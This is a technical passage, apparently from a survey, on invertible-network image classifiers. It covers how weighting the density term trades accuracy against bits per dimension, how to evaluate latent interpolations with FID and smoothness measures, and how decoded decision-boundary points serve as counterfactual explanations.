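With 100 classes, plain class-conditional likelihood does little better than guessing, which would be wrong 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, training with both terms sacrifices little accuracy or likelihood. Compared with the class term alone, γ = 1 adds 1.55 points of error and removes 96% of the excess in bits per dimension. Ardizzone and colleagues describe this as a penalty of about 10% on each measure. That figure is right for bits per dimension and for error relative to the ordinary linear head, but the error is 18% higher than with the class term alone.

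These comparisons don't show how good the density model is in absolute terms. Even when trained with the image term alone, the network is far behind Glow, which reaches 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues' Glow classifier, which weighted the label as γ = 1 does, had an error of 16.8% at 3.54 bits per dimension. So the same nominal weight can give very different results in different networks.

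The best weight also depends on the dataset. Ardizzone and colleagues tried γ = 0.1, 1 and 10 on CIFAR-100, and the networks with γ = 1 and 10 behaved almost as if trained with the class term alone. They attribute this to the harder task, which keeps the class term large, giving it more influence at the same γ.

### Results on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues used the same loss to train a network on 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs. They call the weight β, but it differs from the β in the derivation above. The image losses they report change in exact proportion to bits per dimension, so they are already averaged over the 150,528 pixel values. Their β = 1 therefore corresponds to γ = 1, and plain class-conditional likelihood to a β of about 0.000007.

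Their accuracies come from ten crops of each validation photograph. ResNet-50 reaches 77.40% in this test, against 75.3% in the i-RevNet comparison, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The overconfidence column covers predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, which should be wrong at most 0.3% of the time, and gives their actual error rate as a multiple of 0.3%.

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Overconfidence |
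|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (image term only) | no classifier | 2.59 | none |
| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 | 4.31 |
| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 | 4.73 |
| 16 | 75.54% | 17.43 | 4.15 |
| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 4.94 |
| Class term only | 76.27% | 47.01 | 5.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | none | 6.75 |

As β rises, each additional point of accuracy adds steadily more bits per dimension. Raising β from 1 to 2 improves accuracy by 4.43 points and adds 1.80 bits per dimension. Raising it from 16 to 32 improves accuracy by 0.64 points and adds 5.25 bits, and dropping the image term altogether improves accuracy by another 0.09 points and adds 24.33 bits. There is little reason to train without the image term if decoding matters at all, since β = 32 is practically as accurate and halves the bits per dimension.

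When β is 4 or higher, the network scores worse than uniform guessing, which gets 8 bits per dimension. Its density score is then of little use for describing photographs, although the network still has an inverse.

A measurement by Mackowiak and colleagues may help explain why the two terms compete. They calculated which pixels most influence a position in the network's final grid. For β up to 4, the influence came mainly from a patch about 64 pixels wide, which is what the downsampling steps would produce without any wider convolutions. For larger β, the patch grew to resemble a trained ResNet's. They suggest that modelling density depends more on local detail than on distant parts of the image. Recognising an object, however, often requires combining distant parts.

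### How much is due to the architecture

The lost accuracy can be split into two parts using the class-only network. The gap between the ResNet and the class-only network is due to the invertible architecture, and the further loss when the image term is added comes from modelling the images.

| Dataset and weight | ResNet error | Architectural cost | Cost of the image term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
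| CIFAR-10, γ = 1 | 6.51% | 2.21 points | 1.55 points | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-100, γ = 0.1 | 29.27% | 4.51 points | 8.79 points | 42.57% |
| ImageNet, β = 1 | 22.60% | 1.13 points | 8.97 points | 32.70% |

On ImageNet, modelling the images causes almost nine tenths of the loss in accuracy, and a larger β can recover most of it. On CIFAR-10, the architecture causes more than half of the loss, and no value of β can recover that part.

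The division is only approximate. If the ordinary linear head represents the invertible architecture instead, the accuracy lost to the architecture rises to 2.71 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.27 on CIFAR-100. The two heads compute nearly the same kind of function, so it is unclear why they differ by 3.76 points on CIFAR-100. Chance could explain their 0.50-point difference on CIFAR-10, where each error rate has a standard error of about 0.3 points with 10,000 test images.

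The ImageNet comparison also favours the invertible network because it is larger than the ResNet, whereas the CIFAR comparisons used equal numbers of parameters. The invertible network's layers have 55.4 million parameters and ResNet-50's have 23.5 million. One forward pass takes 9.08 billion operations instead of 4.07 billion. At equal size or equal computation, the invertible architecture would probably reduce ImageNet accuracy by more than 1.13 points.

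Giving the class centres a separate value for each of 150,528 latent dimensions and 1,000 classes would require 150 million parameters. Mackowiak and colleagues instead learned the 3,072 channel averages of each centre freely and built the remaining values from 128 shared vectors, which reduced the number to about 22 million. This brought the model's total to 77.5 million, three times that of ResNet-50. When they set the remaining values to zero, accuracy fell by several percentage points, so the classifier uses more of the code than the channel averages.

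### Hybrid models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, combined density and classification in a simpler way. Their flow has a single Gaussian for all classes, and an ordinary linear classifier takes the latent code as its input. Training maximises

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

Here λ weights the density term, so a larger λ favours modelling the images. Dividing the objective by λ gives an equivalent γ of 1/(λD).

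The review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) describes the density term as a regulariser, since it forces the features to follow a chosen distribution. The term adds little computation because the flow already computes the code and the determinant in one forward pass.

Nalisnick and colleagues used Glow as the flow and tested it on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The table gives the error and bits per dimension.

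| λ | Equivalent γ | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | class term only | 0.67%, 81.80 | 4.26%, 15.40 |
| 0.01/D | 100 | 0.73%, 1.83 | not reported |
| 0.1/D | 10 | not reported | 4.86%, 3.35 |
| 1/D | 1 | 2.22%, 1.26 | 5.23%, 2.40 |
| 10/D | 0.1 | 4.01%, 1.25 | 7.27%, 2.23 |

A very small density term achieves most of the improvement. On MNIST, λ = 0.01/D reduced the score from 81.80 to 1.83 bits per dimension, with six more mistakes among 10,000 digits. It also more than halved the average loss on the labels, from 0.082 to 0.035, so the predicted probabilities became more reliable. Raising λ from 1/D to 10/D almost doubled the error and improved the density by only 0.01 bits per dimension.

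A hybrid can also learn from unlabelled images, because computing log p(x) doesn't require labels. Training on 1,000 labelled digits alone gave an error of 6.61%. Adding the other training images without labels reduced the error to 0.99%, but Nalisnick and colleagues also used two other techniques for unlabelled data in that experiment.

For decoding, a hybrid differs from a model trained with the loss of Ardizzone and colleagues mainly in the shape of its latent space. Their loss gives each class its own Gaussian, so separating the classes doesn't conflict with the latent distribution, whereas a hybrid's classifier has to separate them within one shared distribution. A hybrid also has no class centre to decode and no density for each class, so it can't show whether an image is typical of a particular class. Both designs are exactly invertible. No experiment here compares them using the same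 network and dataset.

### Recent generative classifiers

Most recent work on generative classifiers for images uses diffusion models instead of flows. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes the usual procedure. The model learns to predict the noise added to an image, given the image's class. To classify a new image, the procedure adds random noise to it many times and has the model predict the noise under each class. It then picks the class with the lowest average error. This error stands in for the likelihood, which a diffusion model can't compute exactly in one pass.

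In 2025, Chen and colleagues built the classifier from a coarse-to-fine image model (VAR) and compared several designs on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An autoencoder turns each image into 680 tokens, each chosen from a fixed list, at increasingly fine resolutions. A transformer predicts the tokens at each resolution from the class and the coarser tokens. For each class, one pass through the transformer gives the probabilities of all the tokens, which are multiplied to get their joint likelihood.

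| Classifier | Type | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | ordinary | 94.20% | 16.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 91.90% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | generative | 90.30% | 415,056 |
| VAR classifier, improved | generative | 89.32% | 4,649 |
| VAR classifier, basic | generative | 83.30% | 14,105 |
| Invertible network, β = 1 | generative | 51.12% | 9.2 |

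The diffusion classifier's accuracy is 1.6 points below ResNet-50's and 3.9 points below the transformer's. Since 100 classes are easier to tell apart than 1,000, the ratio of errors gives a fairer comparison with the earlier results than the difference in points. The diffusion classifier makes 1.2 times as many errors as ResNet-50, and the improved VAR classifier makes 1.3 times as many. In Mackowiak and colleagues' ImageNet test, the invertible network made 1.4 times as many at β = 1 and 1.05 times as many with the class term alone. By this measure, the newer models have narrowed the gap for classifiers that also model images well.

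The diffusion classifier uses about 100,000 times as many operations as ResNet-50. It first tests 25 noisy copies of the image for each class, which takes 2,500 passes for 100 classes, then runs more passes for the five best candidates. The improved VAR classifier saves computation by using the coarser tokens to rule out most classes, but still uses about 1,100 times as many operations as ResNet-50. An invertible network with a Gaussian per class needs one pass, followed by a comparison with every class's centre.

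The invertible network's 51.12% is hard to reconcile with the 67.30% that Mackowiak and colleagues measured on all 1,000 classes. Removing wrong classes from the list can't turn a correct prediction into a mistake, so accuracy should have risen, as it did for ResNet-50. The chosen classes aren't unusually hard, judging by the other networks' results. It seems more likely that the two groups prepared the images or ran the network differently. Until someone reproduces the low figure, it is weak evidence against invertible classifiers.

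Fine-tuning the VAR classifier to separate the correct class from a wrong one raised its accuracy from 83.30% to 88.68%. Averaging the likelihood over slightly noisy versions of the image's features raised it to 88.26% without fine-tuning, and the two changes together raised it to 89.72%. Averaging helps because the tokens are unstable. In one example, noise that hardly changed the decoded picture changed 69% of its tokens.

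Neither the autoencoder nor the diffusion classifier offers the exact inverse of an invertible network. The autoencoder's tokens come from a fixed list, so there are only finitely many combinations, and some different images must share the same one. Its reconstruction is usually very close to the original, but not exact. The diffusion classifier doesn't compute a single code for the image. A diffusion model can define an invertible map through a differential equation, but this classifier doesn't use that map.

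Among recent models with an exact inverse, the TarFlow classifiers reached at most 61.6% accuracy on all 1,000 classes, using images of 64 × 64 pixels. The accuracy gap has narrowed mostly for models without an exact inverse.

### Why bits per dimension can't choose the weight alone

Bits per dimension is a poor guide to how decoded images look. In a standard example, one model produces excellent pictures, and a second model uses the first 1% of the time and produces pure noise the other 99%. The second model gives every real image at least a hundredth of the density that the first does, so its score is worse by at most log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits per image. That is 0.002 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.00004 on ImageNet, which is too small to notice in a table.

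A model can also fail in the opposite way, by producing only perfect copies of its training photographs. Everything it generates looks real, but it gives new photographs almost no density and so scores terribly on the test images.

Ardizzone and colleagues report a less extreme case. Their network trained with plain class-conditional likelihood scores within 0.01 bits per dimension of the best network, but its generated images look generic and much the same for every class because the class centres have collapsed together.

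They also found that as γ rose, images decoded from random codes deteriorated faster than images decoded from codes between those of two real images. The codes of real images seemed to lie some distance from the learned centres, so random codes drawn around a centre came from a region with little training data. Because a network can decode one kind of code well and another badly, it has to be tested on the kind that the application needs.

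Generating images well doesn't guarantee good classification either. Chen and colleagues tested MeanFlow, a model designed to generate images in very few steps, as a classifier. With 25 noisy copies per class, its accuracy was 50.30%, compared with 86.32% for the diffusion model.

### A procedure for choosing the weight

The results above suggest a procedure that fixes the accuracy requirement first and then judges the images directly.

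1. Decide what the decoded images are for and how much accuracy the application can give up. Measure the loss against an ordinary classifier with similar computation, not just against the invertible network's own best result.
2. Train the invertible network with the class term alone and with the image term alone. If the class-only network already loses too much accuracy, changing the weight won't help, and the architecture has to change.
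3. Divide the image term by the number of pixel values, then train networks with γ spaced by factors of about three. Ardizzone and colleagues covered the range from 0.02 to 50. Repeat the most promising settings with different random starting weights.
4. Train every network until both measures stop improving. In *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (2021), a pure classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 settled after about 250 passes through the data, but a hybrid with λ = 1 was still improving in accuracy and density after 400.
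5. Check the inverse of each network numerically, including on edited codes, and reject those that fail.
6. Decode the same set of codes with each remaining network that meets the accuracy requirement. Let people rate the images without knowing the weights, and use bits per dimension only as a supplementary measure.
7. Make the choice on validation images, then measure the accuracy of the chosen network once on test images that played no part in it.

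On ImageNet, a limit of six points below ResNet-50 requires an accuracy of at least 71.40%, which all the networks with β = 2 or more meet. A limit of two points requires 75.40%, which the networks with β = 16 or more meet. No network meets a limit of one point, because even the class-only network loses 1.13 points. Within each group that qualifies, the smallest β is the natural one to try first because it gives the image term the most influence, but confirming that it is the best requires checking the decoded images.

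Mackowiak and colleagues preferred β = 2 because they also wanted the network to detect damaged photographs by their unusual density. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the β = 2 network had an average detection score of 73.6, compared with 67.9 for β = 1 and 44.2 for the class-only network. Its classification accuracy was also 4.43 points higher than that of β = 1, though its bits per dimension were worse.

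## Interpolating between images to test the inverted model

Latent interpolation is the most common way of judging an inverted network by the pictures it produces. It decodes a series of points between the latent codes of two images. Like edited codes, these points were not computed from images, so the test gives some idea of how far to trust the picture decoded from an edited code. The result also depends on which images and path the tester chooses, so both should be fixed before looking at any pictures.

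### The procedure

1. Choose pairs of images at random from the test set. Include pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes, and report the two groups separately.
2. Encode both images of each pair to get the codes z₀ = f(x₀) and z₁ = f(x₁).
3. Take evenly spaced points on a path between the codes. On a straight path, these are z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁, with t running from 0 to 1.
4. Decode each point to get x(t) = f⁻¹(z(t)).
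5. Compare each decoded image with the pixel blend (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁.
6. Repeat the test with the same pairs on an untrained copy of the network, to see how much of the result comes from the architecture.

At t = 0 and t = 1, the decoded images are x₀ and x₁. Any invertible network reconstructs these exactly, even an untrained one, so the endpoints don't test what the network has learned. Between them, whether the decoded arrays look like images depends on how training has arranged the latent space.

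An experiment with diffusion models shows that a method can reconstruct images well but interpolate poorly. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) generated images from known noise and used several methods to estimate that noise from the images. They then generated images from points between the true noise and the estimate. Methods based on fixed-point iteration reconstructed the original images well but gave poor pictures in between, while methods based on a rougher approximation did the opposite. A bijective network gives each image only one code, so it can't fail in this particular way, but its interpolations still need to be tested separately.

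The pixel blend is the baseline because the network f(x) = x produces it. If a car is on the left in one photograph and on the right in the other, a better interpolation would show one solid car moving across the picture. In *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018), Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues write that a good interpolation should change the content smoothly from one end to the other, and each intermediate image should be indistinguishable from real data. They also illustrate four ways to fail: fading between the pixels, jumping abruptly from one image to the other, taking a needlessly long route, and taking the right route but through unrealistic images.

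### Straight and spherical paths

A straight path can produce poor images even when the model is good. Suppose the codes follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, which a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 is trained to produce. The squared length of a code is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so a typical code has a length of √3,072 ≈ 55.4. High and low values mostly cancel out in such a long sum, so the standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7. Nearly all codes therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

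The midpoint of two independent codes lies well inside this shell. Averaging halves the variance of each coordinate, so the midpoint has a length of about √1,536 ≈ 39.2, about 23 standard deviations below the typical length. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the same example for 100 dimensions, where the length falls from about 10 to 7, more than four standard deviations.

The normal density is higher at the midpoint than at either end, because it rises towards the origin. But the region near the origin has so little volume that almost no codes fall there. Training on real images therefore has little effect on what the inverse produces there.

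Fadel, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Interpolation in Normalizing Flows*, show the effect on photographs of faces. They found that the origin of Glow's latent space decodes to a kind of average face, and the middle of a straight path passes close enough to the origin to pick up features of this face. In one example, an image between two women's faces had a mouth and a shine on the forehead that neither woman had. In another, glasses disappeared halfway along the path and then reappeared. On CIFAR-10, the middle images tended to be almost colourless, with dark objects on a bright background. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) describes similar results in diffusion models, where codes that are too short give washed-out images with little detail.

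White proposed following an arc instead, using a formula that Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for animating rotations. If θ is the angle between the two codes, spherical interpolation computes

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₀ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₁

The angle between two independent codes in 3,072 dimensions is typically within a degree or so of 90°. Spherical interpolation therefore gives each code a weight of sin 45° ≈ 0.71 at the midpoint, instead of 0.5. If both codes have the same length, the spherical midpoint is the straight midpoint multiplied by 1.41, which brings its length back to 55.4.

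The correction assumes that the codes follow the normal distribution. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that a straight path between independent normal codes changes the distribution, while a spherical path preserves it in the limit of many dimensions. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) says that in a diffusion model, the codes of real images are normally distributed only if the inversion has added enough noise.

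The codes of real images can also have the right length without resembling random draws. A code whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 has a length of √3,072, but a normal distribution would practically never produce it. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) mentions that, in diffusion models, spherical interpolation works worse between the codes of real photographs than between codes drawn from the latent distribution. *There and Back Again* (2024) also found that interpolating between inverted codes gave lower-quality, less varied images, and that removing correlations between the codes' coordinates improved them.

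Another correction keeps the direction of each point on the straight path but changes its length to a weighted average of the lengths at the two ends. Unlike rescaling every point to 55.4, this leaves the end points unchanged. Fadel and colleagues point out that the points are no longer evenly spaced. For perpendicular codes of equal length, five points that divide the straight path evenly end up at 11°, 27°, 45°, 63° and 79° along the 90° arc, instead of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, so the outer four are slightly closer to the real images at the ends.

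### When each class has its own Gaussian

In the networks of Ardizzone and colleagues, the codes of each class should form a shell around that class's centre μ_y, not around the origin. An arc around the origin between two codes of the same class therefore passes inside the shell. In 3,072 dimensions, typical codes are 55.4 from their class centre. If that centre is 30 from the origin, the arc's midpoint is only about 50.7 from the centre.

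A more suitable path for two images of the same class subtracts the centre from both codes, interpolates spherically between the remainders, and adds the centre back. For images of classes a and b, the centre can move in a straight line at the same time:

z(t) = (1 − t)μ_a + tμ_b + s(t)

where s(t) is the spherical path from z₀ − μ_a to z₁ − μ_b. Since real codes seemed to lie some distance from the learned centres, the average code of each class's training images may be a better choice for μ_a and μ_b.

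Every path of this kind crosses the sparsely populated region between two well-separated classes, and checking a code's distance from the class centres doesn't detect this region. If the centres are 6 apart, a code halfway between the classes is typically 55.5 from each centre, while a code within a class is typically 55.4 from its own centre. That difference is well within the normal variation. Yet the density along the line joining the centres falls at the midpoint to about a fiftieth of its value at a centre, as in the two-Gaussian example.

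A network trained only with cross-entropy, such as i-RevNet, has no prescribed latent distribution, so the argument for a spherical path applies only if the measured codes form a shell. A straight path at least makes the averages that i-RevNet's head uses change at a constant rate.

### Interpolations judged by eye

Jacobsen and colleagues decoded points along straight lines between pairs of images in the latent space of the bijective i-RevNet. Each pair consisted of faces from a 3D face model, textures or ImageNet photographs. The intermediate images were noisy but mostly recognisable, and were not pixel blends. The noise appeared even when the two end images differed only slightly. Some changes of shape, such as 3D head rotation, seemed to follow the straight path, with the decoded images showing the head at angles between the two original views.

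This result is interesting because the network learned only to classify ImageNet photographs, and its training loss did not reward sensible images between two codes. But the evidence is a few selected sequences, and Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted the step sizes by hand. Hand-picked steps can make the path look more even than it is, because they can be small where the image changes quickly.

The rotation would be easy to test quantitatively, because a 3D face model can render the head at any angle, including the true halfway view. If the network has learned to represent rotation as a straight line, the decoded midpoint should be much closer to this view than the pixel blend is. The test would need many faces and angles, and an untrained network as a control.

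Ardizzone and colleagues also judged interpolations by eye, and found that they became steadily worse as γ rose. They interpolated between two CIFAR-10 test images with each network and showed one row of pictures per network. At low γ, the intermediate images looked plausible.

Using the same two images for every network makes the rows easier to compare, and the trend fits the measured rise in bits per dimension. But one pair can't show how much the result varies between pairs. Interpolating between images of the same class would also help show whether the decline comes from the emptier gap between classes or from the weaker image term, since such a path needn't cross a gap. If those interpolations deteriorated just as much, the gap couldn't be the main cause.

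In more recent work, researchers still commonly judge interpolations by eye. *Entropy-Informed Weighting Channel Normalizing Flow for Deep Generative Models* (2024) presents decoded paths on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and, based on the pictures, describes the transitions between distinct classes as smooth.

### Measuring whether the images look real

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) between decoded and real images can replace part of this judgement. To apply it to Glow, Fadel and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 training images, decoded five points between each pair, and compared the resulting 50,000 images with the training set.

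They also trained a version of Glow in which every code has the same length, so the codes lie on the surface of a sphere and spherical paths between them stay on it. The codes follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which concentrates them around one direction. The table gives the results for the least concentrated version. A lower FID is better, and "any pair" includes pairs from the same class and from different classes.

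| Dataset and path | FID, same class | FID, any pair | Bits per dimension, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, straight | 5.10 | 9.78 | 1.33 |
| MNIST, length-corrected | 5.12 | 11.66 | 1.44 |
| MNIST, spherical with fixed-length codes | 3.84 | 6.70 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, straight | 58.63 | 63.17 | 2.64 |
| CIFAR-10, length-corrected | 14.29 | 16.83 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-10, spherical with fixed-length codes | 51.08 | 56.13 | 2.78 |

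On CIFAR-10, correcting the length cut the FID to about a quarter of its original value without changing the network. A poor score on a straight path can therefore result from the path rather than the network. On MNIST, the correction made no difference within classes and worsened results for mixed pairs.

Fadel and colleagues attribute the low CIFAR-10 scores to the uneven spacing, which places more of the decoded images close to real training images. The spacing does have this effect, but for nearly perpendicular codes it shifts the points by less than 4° on a 90° arc, which seems too little to explain a fourfold improvement. Scoring only the midpoints would largely settle whether the spacing is responsible, because the correction doesn't move a midpoint closer to either end when both codes have the same length.

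The fixed-length version improved the CIFAR-10 score much less, possibly because its codes cluster around one direction. In the version shown in the table, a typical code should lie about 52° from that direction, while the midpoint of two independent codes lies only about 42° from it. The spherical path keeps the right length but still leaves the region where most codes are.

The end points come from the same training set that serves as the reference for all these scores, so an interpolation that merely repeated the two end images would score almost perfectly. The effect may be large, since images decoded from random codes on MNIST had an FID of 34.53, about seven times that of the straight paths within a class. A stricter test would use pairs of test images, score only the midpoints, and compare them with other test images. It would also report scores for the pixel blends and for an equally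 large set of real images.

Bits per dimension is a worse guide to realism. On CIFAR-10, images from straight paths within a class had 2.64 bits per dimension, compared with 3.52 for real test images under the same model. The interpolated images are therefore more probable than real ones under the model, yet their FID is poor. Fadel and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the interpolated images' shorter codes, which have a higher density under the normal distribution. If the codes followed that distribution exactly, their shorter length would account for only about 0.28 of the 0.88-bit difference, so the determinant probably also contributes.

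Density is still useful if the tester looks for values that are unusual in either direction. A decoded midpoint that takes far fewer bits to encode than real images is as suspicious as one that takes far more. Along a path, the length of the code and the log-determinant should each stay within the range for real test images.

*Normalizing Flows with Multi-Scale Autoregressive Priors* (2020) provides further evidence that the path matters. Its flow has a latent distribution with several peaks, and the method adjusts the intermediate images in about 100 optimisation steps instead of following a straight line. The resulting images looked better than those from straight paths, especially near the middle. They also had better Inception scores, which are higher when a pretrained classifier confidently assigns the images to a variety of classes.

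### Measuring whether the change is smooth

A sequence can consist entirely of realistic images and still jump from one end to the other. Measuring the distance between consecutive images in the feature space of a pretrained network can reveal this, since distances there correspond better to visible differences than pixel distances do. The distances should be squared before they are added, so that a large jump counts more than several small steps covering the same total distance. For example, a total distance of 10 gives a sum of squares of 10 if it is covered in ten equal steps, but 100 if it is covered in a single step.

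Perceptual path length is a standard measure of this kind. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) uses it to compare the interpolations of several diffusion autoencoders on 200 image pairs, taking a lower value as a sign of smoother change.

Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, examined how far a straight latent path is from the shortest one. They measured the length of a path z(t) by the change in the decoder's output:

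length = ∫ ‖J(z(t)) · z′(t)‖ dt

Here J is the Jacobian of the decoder, and z′(t) is the direction and speed of travel through the latent space. They tested a variational autoencoder, a model whose encoder and decoder are separate networks, with a two-dimensional latent space and four kinds of MNIST digit. From 1,000 random starting points, they moved in the direction that changed the image most, then searched for a shorter path between the same ends. The path they found was on average 10.2% shorter than the straight one, but the figure varied widely across the latent space.

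Comparing two models on the same few image pairs is unreliable, because a pair may have a nearly direct path in one model and a roundabout one in the other. Michelis and Becker tried 20 random pairs on two autoencoders and found that the path between two images could often be shortened much more in one model than in the other. They suggest comparing models only on pairs whose paths can be shortened by a similar amount in both, and give three of the 20 as an example. Reporting the average over many random pairs is simpler and keeps the difficult cases.

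A bijective network has a code for every array of pixel values, including every blend of two images. The shortest path between two images in pixel space is therefore the pixel blend itself, so a shorter path doesn't mean a better interpolation. The autoencoder of Michelis and Becker has less of this problem because its two-dimensional latent space can't represent most blends. Testing an invertible network requires measuring distances in a perceptual feature space and checking that the images look real.

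The class probabilities from the network's own head can't be used to judge the decoded images along the path. In the design of Ardizzone and colleagues, the head is linear, so the log-odds between two classes change at a constant rate along a straight path. If they run from 8 to −8, the first class has a probability of 98.2% a quarter of the way along and 50% in the middle. The two end codes alone determine this smooth transition, so it would be the same even if every image in between were noise.

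A separately trained classifier is more informative than the invertible network's own probabilities because it receives only the decoded images. If the two models' predictions change at about the same point, the visible content has probably changed along with the class. The network's own probabilities can still show when a path passes through a third class, for example if a path from a car to a ship crosses a region that the head assigns to aeroplanes.

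Smoothness and realism are easiest to measure when the correct interpolation is known. Berthelot and colleagues created 32 × 32 pixel images of a 16-pixel line starting at the centre. Only the line's angle varies, so a correct interpolation rotates it in equal steps by the shortest route. They scored how far each decoded image was from the nearest real line and how evenly the angle changed, with zero as the best score for both.

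The scores for realism and smoothness often disagreed. One autoencoder was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the code. Its images were about as realistic as those from an adversarial autoencoder, which uses a second network to shape the distribution of codes (0.0029 and 0.0033). But the dropout version scored worse on smoothness, 0.74 against 0.14, because it tended to repeat the first image and then switch to the second. A variational autoencoder modelled the data well and produced realistic lines, but they turned unevenly and often rotated further than necessary. The same images would suit a test of an invertible network, with ranges of angles as the classes.

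### Whether good interpolation predicts anything else

Researchers often present smooth interpolations as evidence that a model has learned the structure of the data instead of memorising its training images. Memorisation alone would give no reason to expect sensible pictures in between. Smooth interpolations are therefore limited evidence that the model generalises, but they don't show that its codes are useful for any particular task.

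Berthelot and colleagues provide some evidence that improving interpolation has a wider benefit. They trained a second network, called a critic, to predict from a decoded image how far along the path it lay. They also trained the autoencoder so that the critic would place every image at an end point. This improved the interpolations, and the codes also worked better in other tasks. They describe this as a possible link between interpolation and useful representations. However, the extra training might have improved both separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with better interpolations will generally have more useful codes.

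For invertible classifiers, good interpolations don't indicate high accuracy. In the networks of Ardizzone and colleagues, raising γ improved classification but made the interpolations worse. To test more fairly whether interpolation quality predicts anything, researchers could hold γ fixed, train many networks from different starting weights, and check whether the networks with the best midpoints also give the most realistic images when someone edits a code for another purpose.

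### False passes and false failures

Pixel-like blending can pass as good interpolation when the two images are already similar. Two centred faces of the same size blend into a fairly convincing third face, even with f(x) = x. Berthelot and colleagues found that interpolating between the codes of an autoencoder trained to remove noise, rather than between pixels, often produced this kind of fade. The fade is easy to see when the object differs in position, size or angle between the two images, because the blend then contains two faint copies of it. Likelihood may not reveal the fade, since the Glow classifier of Fetaya and colleagues gave blends of CIFAR-10 images a slightly higher average likelihood than real images.

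Hand-picked pairs can make almost any model look better than it is. In one comparison of models, White used the first three images of the validation set so that readers could see he hadn't selected favourable ones, but three images are still a small sample. There should also be enough random pairs to cover the different combinations of classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which form 45 pairs, and the two classes are much more alike in some pairs than in others.

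A good model can fail this test when there is no sensible image halfway between the two originals, as with a frog and a truck. Pairs from the same class give a fairer test, though two photographs in a class may still have little in common. A bad midpoint on a straight path also doesn't show that the model is bad if a spherical or length-corrected path between the same codes gives a good one.

Even a smooth and realistic sequence may consist mostly of changes that the classifier ignores. With ten Gaussians of equal width, the class probabilities depend on at most nine directions in the latent space, the ones spanned by the differences between the class centres. For a CIFAR-10 image, the other 3,063 directions have no effect on the prediction. One can test their influence by splitting the difference z₁ − z₀ into a part d_s within the nine directions and a part d_n perpendicular to them, and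 then decoding

z₀ + t · d_n

for t from 0 to 1. Every class probability stays constant along this path. If the decoded images still change from the first picture into something like the second, most of what a viewer sees in the full interpolation has no bearing on the network's decision.

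## Changing the predicted class in latent space and inspecting the image

Altering an image's latent code until the predicted class changes, then decoding it, produces a counterfactual image. Comparing this image with the original shows which visible changes affect the classifier's decision. Finding a counterfactual image for an ordinary classifier requires a search, but for an invertible network with a linear head, it can be calculated with a formula because the boundary between two classes is flat in latent space.

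### The nearest point on the decision boundary

For two classes, a linear head computes the score s(z) = w·z + b and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The codes with a score of zero form a flat surface perpendicular to w, so the shortest way to it from any code runs along w. Moving from z to z − tw lowers the score by t‖w‖². The score reaches zero at t = s(z)/‖w‖², so the nearest boundary point is

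z_p = z − (s(z)/‖w‖²) w

and its distance from z is |s(z)|/‖w‖.

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (3, 4), the score w·z + b is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the distance from z to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The projected code is (3, 4) − (20/25)(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), and its score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. If the network is bijective, decoding this code gives an image that lies exactly on the classifier's decision boundary.

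With more than two classes, the boundary between classes i and j has w = w_i − w_j and b = b_i − b_j. A third class may score higher than both at the projected point, so one has to check all the scores.

*Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* defines the explanation of a decision as the difference between the image and the decoded boundary image, f⁻¹(z) − f⁻¹(z_p). Its main demonstration uses a network with over 99% accuracy on MNIST. For each digit, the method finds the boundary between the two most probable classes and decodes points in latent space between the digit and that boundary. As an 8 moved towards the boundary with 3, its left half faded, and as a 7 moved towards the boundary with 2, a line appeared at the bottom. The paper shows two digits of each kind. The changes are what a person would expect, but they could not be checked against independent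 knowledge of what the network used.

In the linear example, z − z_p is (2.4, 3.2), so the two coordinates contribute 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 and 4 × 3.2 = 12.8 to the score of 20. For a non-linear network, the method approximates each input's contribution by multiplying its difference from the boundary point by the network's gradient at that point. A second experiment tested the method on artificial data with ten inputs, of which three were known to be informative. It picked out the right three, as did a random forest.

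A third experiment used two classes of points that formed interlocking half-moons in two dimensions, where the whole boundary can be drawn. The boundary followed their shape only roughly with 1% of the training data, but closely with all of it. The gap between the classes in latent space was also wider with all the data.

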